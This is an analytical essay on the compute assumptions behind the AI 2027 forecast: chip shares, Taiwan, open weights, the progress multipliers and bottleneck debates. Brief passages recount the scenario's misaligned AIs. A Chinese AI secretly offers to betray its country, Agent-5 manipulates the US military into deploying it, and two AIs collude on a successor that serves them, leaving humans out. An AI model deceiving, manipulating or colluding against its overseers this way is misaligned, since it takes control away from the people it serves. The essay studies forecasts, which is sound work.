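In November the President carries out the government's plan to shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for a place in OpenBrain's project. OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%. American companies have another 20%, but it is too scattered or too hard to secure to consolidate, or is already in critical use.

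OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, up from twice as much. At the growth rate Dean gives the leading company, OpenBrain's lead in compute rises from about seven months to sixteen. The AI Futures Project argues that compute now matters more, because AIs do all the research in both countries and brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

Compute has a smaller role in the scenario's numbers. In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent-1 has 150, so OpenBrain has five times the compute but only a third more research speed. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40%. If the 150 already includes this slowdown, as the multipliers in Dean's security forecast do, DeepCent would be at 250 without the attacks, ahead of OpenBrain, and the recovery depends on sabotage as well as the merger. Even without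 the attacks, OpenBrain could still have the better model, because the multiplier leaves out the direct benefit of larger training runs.

The merger also raises the risk of war. China fears that America will build a permanent lead, and considers fighting if it can't get a mutual slowdown. In July 2028 China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray it. DeepCent-2 and the American Safer-4 divide the resources of space according to their relative power, and Safer-4 gets most of them. The AI Futures Project attributes these favourable terms to DeepCent-2 having less compute and being less capable. Compute gives the American side more bargaining power, but humans benefit only because Safer-4 is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended.

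### Why the lead prevents a treaty

In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. China's leader fears that the US could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have persuaded him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. When the lead was two months, the Americans had thought it too short to use any of it for safety.

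After that, the balance of compute has little effect on what happens to humans. OpenBrain's Agent-5 uses the Chinese threat to persuade the US military to deploy it, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both AIs are misaligned, and they agree on a joint successor that serves them both. More Chinese compute might have changed the terms the two AIs reached, but neither country's people had any part in the actual agreement.

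### If China had half or twice the compute

The table below keeps OpenBrain at 20% of the world's compute before the merger and 50% after it, and assumes that DeepCent can use all of China's share. It converts the ratios into months at the same growth rate as before.

| China's share | OpenBrain's advantage before merger | OpenBrain's advantage after merger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4x (14 months) | 10x (23 months) |
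| 10% (scenario) | 2x (7 months) | 5x (16 months) |
| 20% | none | 2.5x (9 months) |

With half the compute, DeepCent would fall further behind after the theft, and OpenBrain could pause for longer without losing its lead, so the case for continuing with Agent-4 would be much weaker. With twice the compute, DeepCent would match OpenBrain's compute, and the stolen model might be enough for it to catch up. A pause would then be dangerous for the US until the merger was complete, but a treaty might be easier to reach because neither side could expect to win.

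By recent estimates, OpenAI would have at most about twice the compute of a fully pooled Chinese project, similar to OpenBrain's lead in the scenario. But a merger of American companies would matter more than it does in the scenario, because American compute is spread across several companies of similar size.

### Cutting off Taiwan

Chinese hawks also propose a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which could stop America's supply of AI chips. TSMC still makes more than 80% of those chips there in August 2027.

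By that date, a blockade would come too late to help China much. It would stop new chips but leave the existing ones running, and the US has about 58M H100e to China's 8M. If the US lost 80% of its new chips, it would still add about 8M over the following year. China would lose chips too, since nearly half of its new compute in the scenario's 2026 figures comes from smuggling and imports. At that rate, China would add 3–4M. After a year, the US would still have between five and six times as much compute as China, down from seven times, and by then the scenario's superintelligences already exist.

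An earlier blockade would have had a much larger effect, because companies install most of the compute behind Agent-3 and Agent-4 after mid-2026. One commenter calculated that if a war had cut off chips from Taiwan and South Korea in 2025, OpenBrain would have needed until May 2030 to do the computing that the forecast has it finishing by March 2027 at the latest. Chinese officials discuss a blockade in mid-2026, when it could still have delayed OpenBrain by years, but choose to steal a model instead.

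### Open weights and distillation

Stealing a model makes less sense if China can get a similar one legally. Anyone can download and run open-weight models for free, and Banerjee argues that stolen weights add little if these models are only a couple of months behind the best ones. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a rival's.

Open weights have strong support in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter supporting them, signed by more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic did not sign, and made an ambiguous statement supporting open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

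But in the scenario, China steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released, so DeepCent cannot download it or buy access to its outputs. OpenBrain releases nothing from the Agent-3 generation until Agent-3-mini in July 2027. An open-weight model released even six months late would be nearly useless in this race, because OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 25 in eight months. Open weights reduce the value of stealing a model mainly when progress is slow or companies release their best models promptly.

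Distillation could matter more once China has some access to a model, whether through a public release or through spies. The scenario's reviewer thought this would depend on whether the model's abilities come mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning, whose results may be easier to copy into another model. Dean expects at least 90% of OpenBrain's training compute in 2027 to go to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. If the stage that uses the most compute also produces most of the abilities, DeepCent could copy much of what separates Agent-3 from the Agent-2 it already has, without stealing the full 10-terabyte file.

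## How much does compute set the pace of the intelligence explosion?

OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to about 50 in September. OpenBrain needs compute to run its AI researchers and the experiments they design. Dean expects running the researchers to take only 6% of the company's compute in 2027. Experiments take much more and are the tighter limit.

| Use of OpenBrain's compute | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
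|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total (H100e) | 4M | 7M | 15M |

### How many AI researchers 6% buys

Dean works through an example with 1,000 projected inference chips, which run models rather than train them. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and can read 720 TB from it per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at four bits each. Dean reserves another 1.8 TB, which leaves 11 TB for running copies of the model to store data about the text they are processing. Each copy needs about 25 GB for this, so 440 copies fit on one chip and 440,000 on all 1,000.

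To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for every copy, the chip has to read the model and all the working memory once:

720 ÷ (5 + 11) = 45 tokens per second

OpenBrain could instead spread each model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. Together the chips would have ten times the bandwidth of one chip and much less data to read, so each copy would produce 1,350 tokens per second. But only 1,000 copies would run, and total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

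The story chooses a point in between. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, or about 400 tokens per second. Its 6% share is then equivalent to about 4,000 of the projected chips. If it divides them into 400 groups of ten, with 500 copies on each group, Dean's method gives almost exactly the story's speed:

10 × 720 ÷ (5 + 500 × 0.025) ≈ 410 tokens per second

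The AI Futures Project equates these 200,000 copies with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30x speed. That is four copies per coder, but the project says in a footnote that each coder uses the equivalent of about eight copies, which would give 25,000 coders.

Dean roughly estimates the model's size by multiplying GPT-4o's estimated 200 billion active parameters by the square root of 1,000, because Agent-2 uses about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. This gives 6.3 trillion, which he treats as 10 trillion. He then expects better algorithms to shrink the best model to 5 trillion parameters in the third quarter of 2027 and 2 trillion in the fourth, so his later estimates of the number of copies assume that the intelligence explosion is already happening.

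The chip also depends on the scenario's AI progress, since Dean expects AI to help design it. His table has the equivalent of 4,000 in use in the first quarter of 2027, but the superhuman coder arrives only in March, which leaves very little time to design and manufacture them. Nvidia's B200, which already exists, has less than half as much memory and bandwidth per H100e. With B200s, OpenBrain could run a little under half as many copies at the same speed. Research would slow by a much smaller proportion, because OpenBrain has more AI researchers than it can run experiments for.

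### Why experiments are the tighter limit

In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's compute for experiments grows about 22-fold, from the equivalent of 240,000 H100s in 2026 to 5.25 million in late 2027. Reallocation contributes more to this than new chips do, because the company's total compute grows 3.75x while the share used for experiments grows 5.8x. Most of the reallocated compute comes from training models and from serving customers. Over 2027, experiments use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than Agent-2's training run. Dean allots 6% of compute to running the AI researchers because running more of them would leave too little for their experiments.

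The reallocation may be smaller than Dean forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's 4% for that year, though the two may define the categories differently. If experiments already took 20% in 2026, raising them to 35% would increase experiment compute only 6.6-fold by late 2027.

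### From fast researchers to the multiplier

The multipliers come from another supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress 5x, close to the story's 4x. Coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

Fast coding helps mainly by getting more out of the same chips. A company can give its most important project all its compute for a while, because the team no longer leaves the chips idle while it writes code. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 1.5–3x gain from this. They estimate further gains of 1.2–2x from running smaller experiments, 1.2–2x from wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs, and 1.1–1.5x from testing more in each experiment. They then reduce the total by up to 20% because copies of one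 model share its blind spots. The result is 5.8x, which they lower to 5x.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which does all the work of the best human researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with the speed alone. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. They assume that a tenth of the compute would reduce the pace of research to 40%, and extend this to a thirtieth:

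30 × 0.4^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 7.7

The supplement gives 7x because it miscalculates the second factor as 0.22 instead of 0.26. The extra workers then multiply progress by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. Lack of diversity roughly halves the total. The result is 26x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 25x.

The 40% figure matters much more than the arithmetic slip. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from 60%, the median answer in an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and lowered it because frontier research depends more on compute. The table shows the effect of changing the 40% figure while keeping their other factors the same.

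| Pace of research with a tenth of the compute | Gain from 30x speed alone | Full multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the poll's median) | 14x | about 50x |
| 40% (their assumption) | 7.7x | about 30x |
| 20% (the lowest answer) | 2.8x | about 10x |

They also checked the multiplier in two other ways. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of frontier companies considered a similar situation, and their answers convert to 24x. A list of separate speed-ups, like the one for the coder, gave 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it "feels too high". Their choice of 25x therefore depends a good deal on judgement.

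By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50x, which the AI Futures Project attributes to the shortage of compute for experiments. The speedup can keep rising only if the AIs choose better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25x, including 3.25x for research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Applying the 3.25x gain twice gives about 10x, so the speedup rises from 25x to 250x.

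The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AIs could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. It extrapolates from differences between humans to far beyond the human range. If the best experiments need a lot of compute, this skill will help much less.

### Why 10x algorithms mean 5x progress

In June 2027, the multiplier is 10, but total progress is only about five times as fast as it would be without AI help, because AI speeds up only the half that comes from algorithms:

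(10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5

At a multiplier of 50, the same calculation gives about 25x, and ordinary growth in compute contributes very little of that. The stock of chips still matters because it determines how many experiments the AIs can run. The shortage of compute is also why OpenBrain starts no giant new training run in 2027.

One footnote in the scenario's PDF gives OpenBrain 100M H100e, which is far too many chips for this stage. In it, the AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same skills. A 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP, so Agent-4 would need 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to learn ten lifetimes of knowledge. The AI Futures Project says a large part of those chips could do this in about three weeks.

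But 100M is Dean's forecast for the entire world at the end of 2027. He gives the leading company about 12M in the third quarter. At the footnote's 40% utilisation, all 12M would need more than three months:

4 × 10²⁸ ÷ (12,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or 96 days

Dean's table gives Agent-4 only 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP of additional training, which the same chips could do in 24 days if OpenBrain used them for nothing else. The current website keeps the comparison with the brain in its main text. The multipliers don't depend on that comparison, but a training run as large as the footnote describes could not produce Agent-4 by September.

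### What the compute forecast does not determine

AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder mainly on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. If the trend kept accelerating, AIs in March 2027 could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. The scenario's forecasters then allow for the gaps between METR's tests and real work.

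Compute contributed to this trend because it grew throughout the period. The timelines model averages the rate of compute growth with the rate of algorithmic progress, but AI assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress. One critic objected that the early date therefore depends heavily on AI speeding up research before the superhuman coder exists. Another commenter tested this by running the model without the early speed-up, and Lifland's median moved from about 2029 to March 2031.

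Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately assume that training compute stops growing after the coder arrives. They estimate how long humans alone would need to reach each milestone, then shorten that time with the multipliers.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Race ending | Multiplier | Time for humans alone to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Mar 2027 (assumed) | Mar 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
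| Superhuman AI researcher | Jul 2027 | Aug 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Nov 2027 | Nov 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Apr 2028 | Dec 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, would take humans about four years, although there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. With a speed multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, the median falls to about four months. Getting from coder to superintelligence takes about a year, but the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

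This calculation also holds experiment compute constant, so it leaves out the growth Dean forecasts. The 40% assumption gives a rough estimate of that growth's effect. OpenBrain's experiment compute grows 5.4-fold between the first and last quarters of 2027, which would make research about twice as fast. That gain is useful but small compared with a multiplier that rises from 5 to 2,000. Under the same assumption, halving experiment compute would stretch a one-year takeoff to about 16 months. If research depends on compute much more strongly than assumed, the forecast would be further off than if the number of chips were moderately wrong.

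### Can labour replace compute?

Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers can use the same compute more efficiently, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas.

One version of this objection uses Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit its total speed. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research could go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AIs can also change which work gets done. Even if each experiment took as long as before, choosing experiments that were twice as informative would double the rate of progress. This is a good reply to the simple version of the law, but it again assumes that research taste has a high ceiling.

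The disagreement about diminishing returns is more serious. Forecasters measure these returns by r, the number of times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Without new chips, improvements speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is about 4. They report that Tom Davidson, who modelled the same process, estimated 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently.

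Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiment compute and data. Even if r began above 1, they would expect it to fall soon, leaving less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most estimates of r measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so miss abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. They may be right, but such gains are much harder to measure, and their estimate of 4 for r comes from their own guess that humans would take five years to get from a median automated researcher to a superhuman one. If that took ten years, r would be about 2.3.

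In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace compute. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, and extra researchers without extra chips would soon achieve little. The historical data can't settle the question because the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

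### Why the forecasts moved

During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts back by years, mostly for reasons other than the number of chips. In July, an update to its timelines model moved the median for a superhuman coder back by 1.5 years. In December, it replaced both its timelines and takeoff models, and the new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it projected less help from AI before that point. Slower expected growth in training compute accounted for a smaller part of the change.
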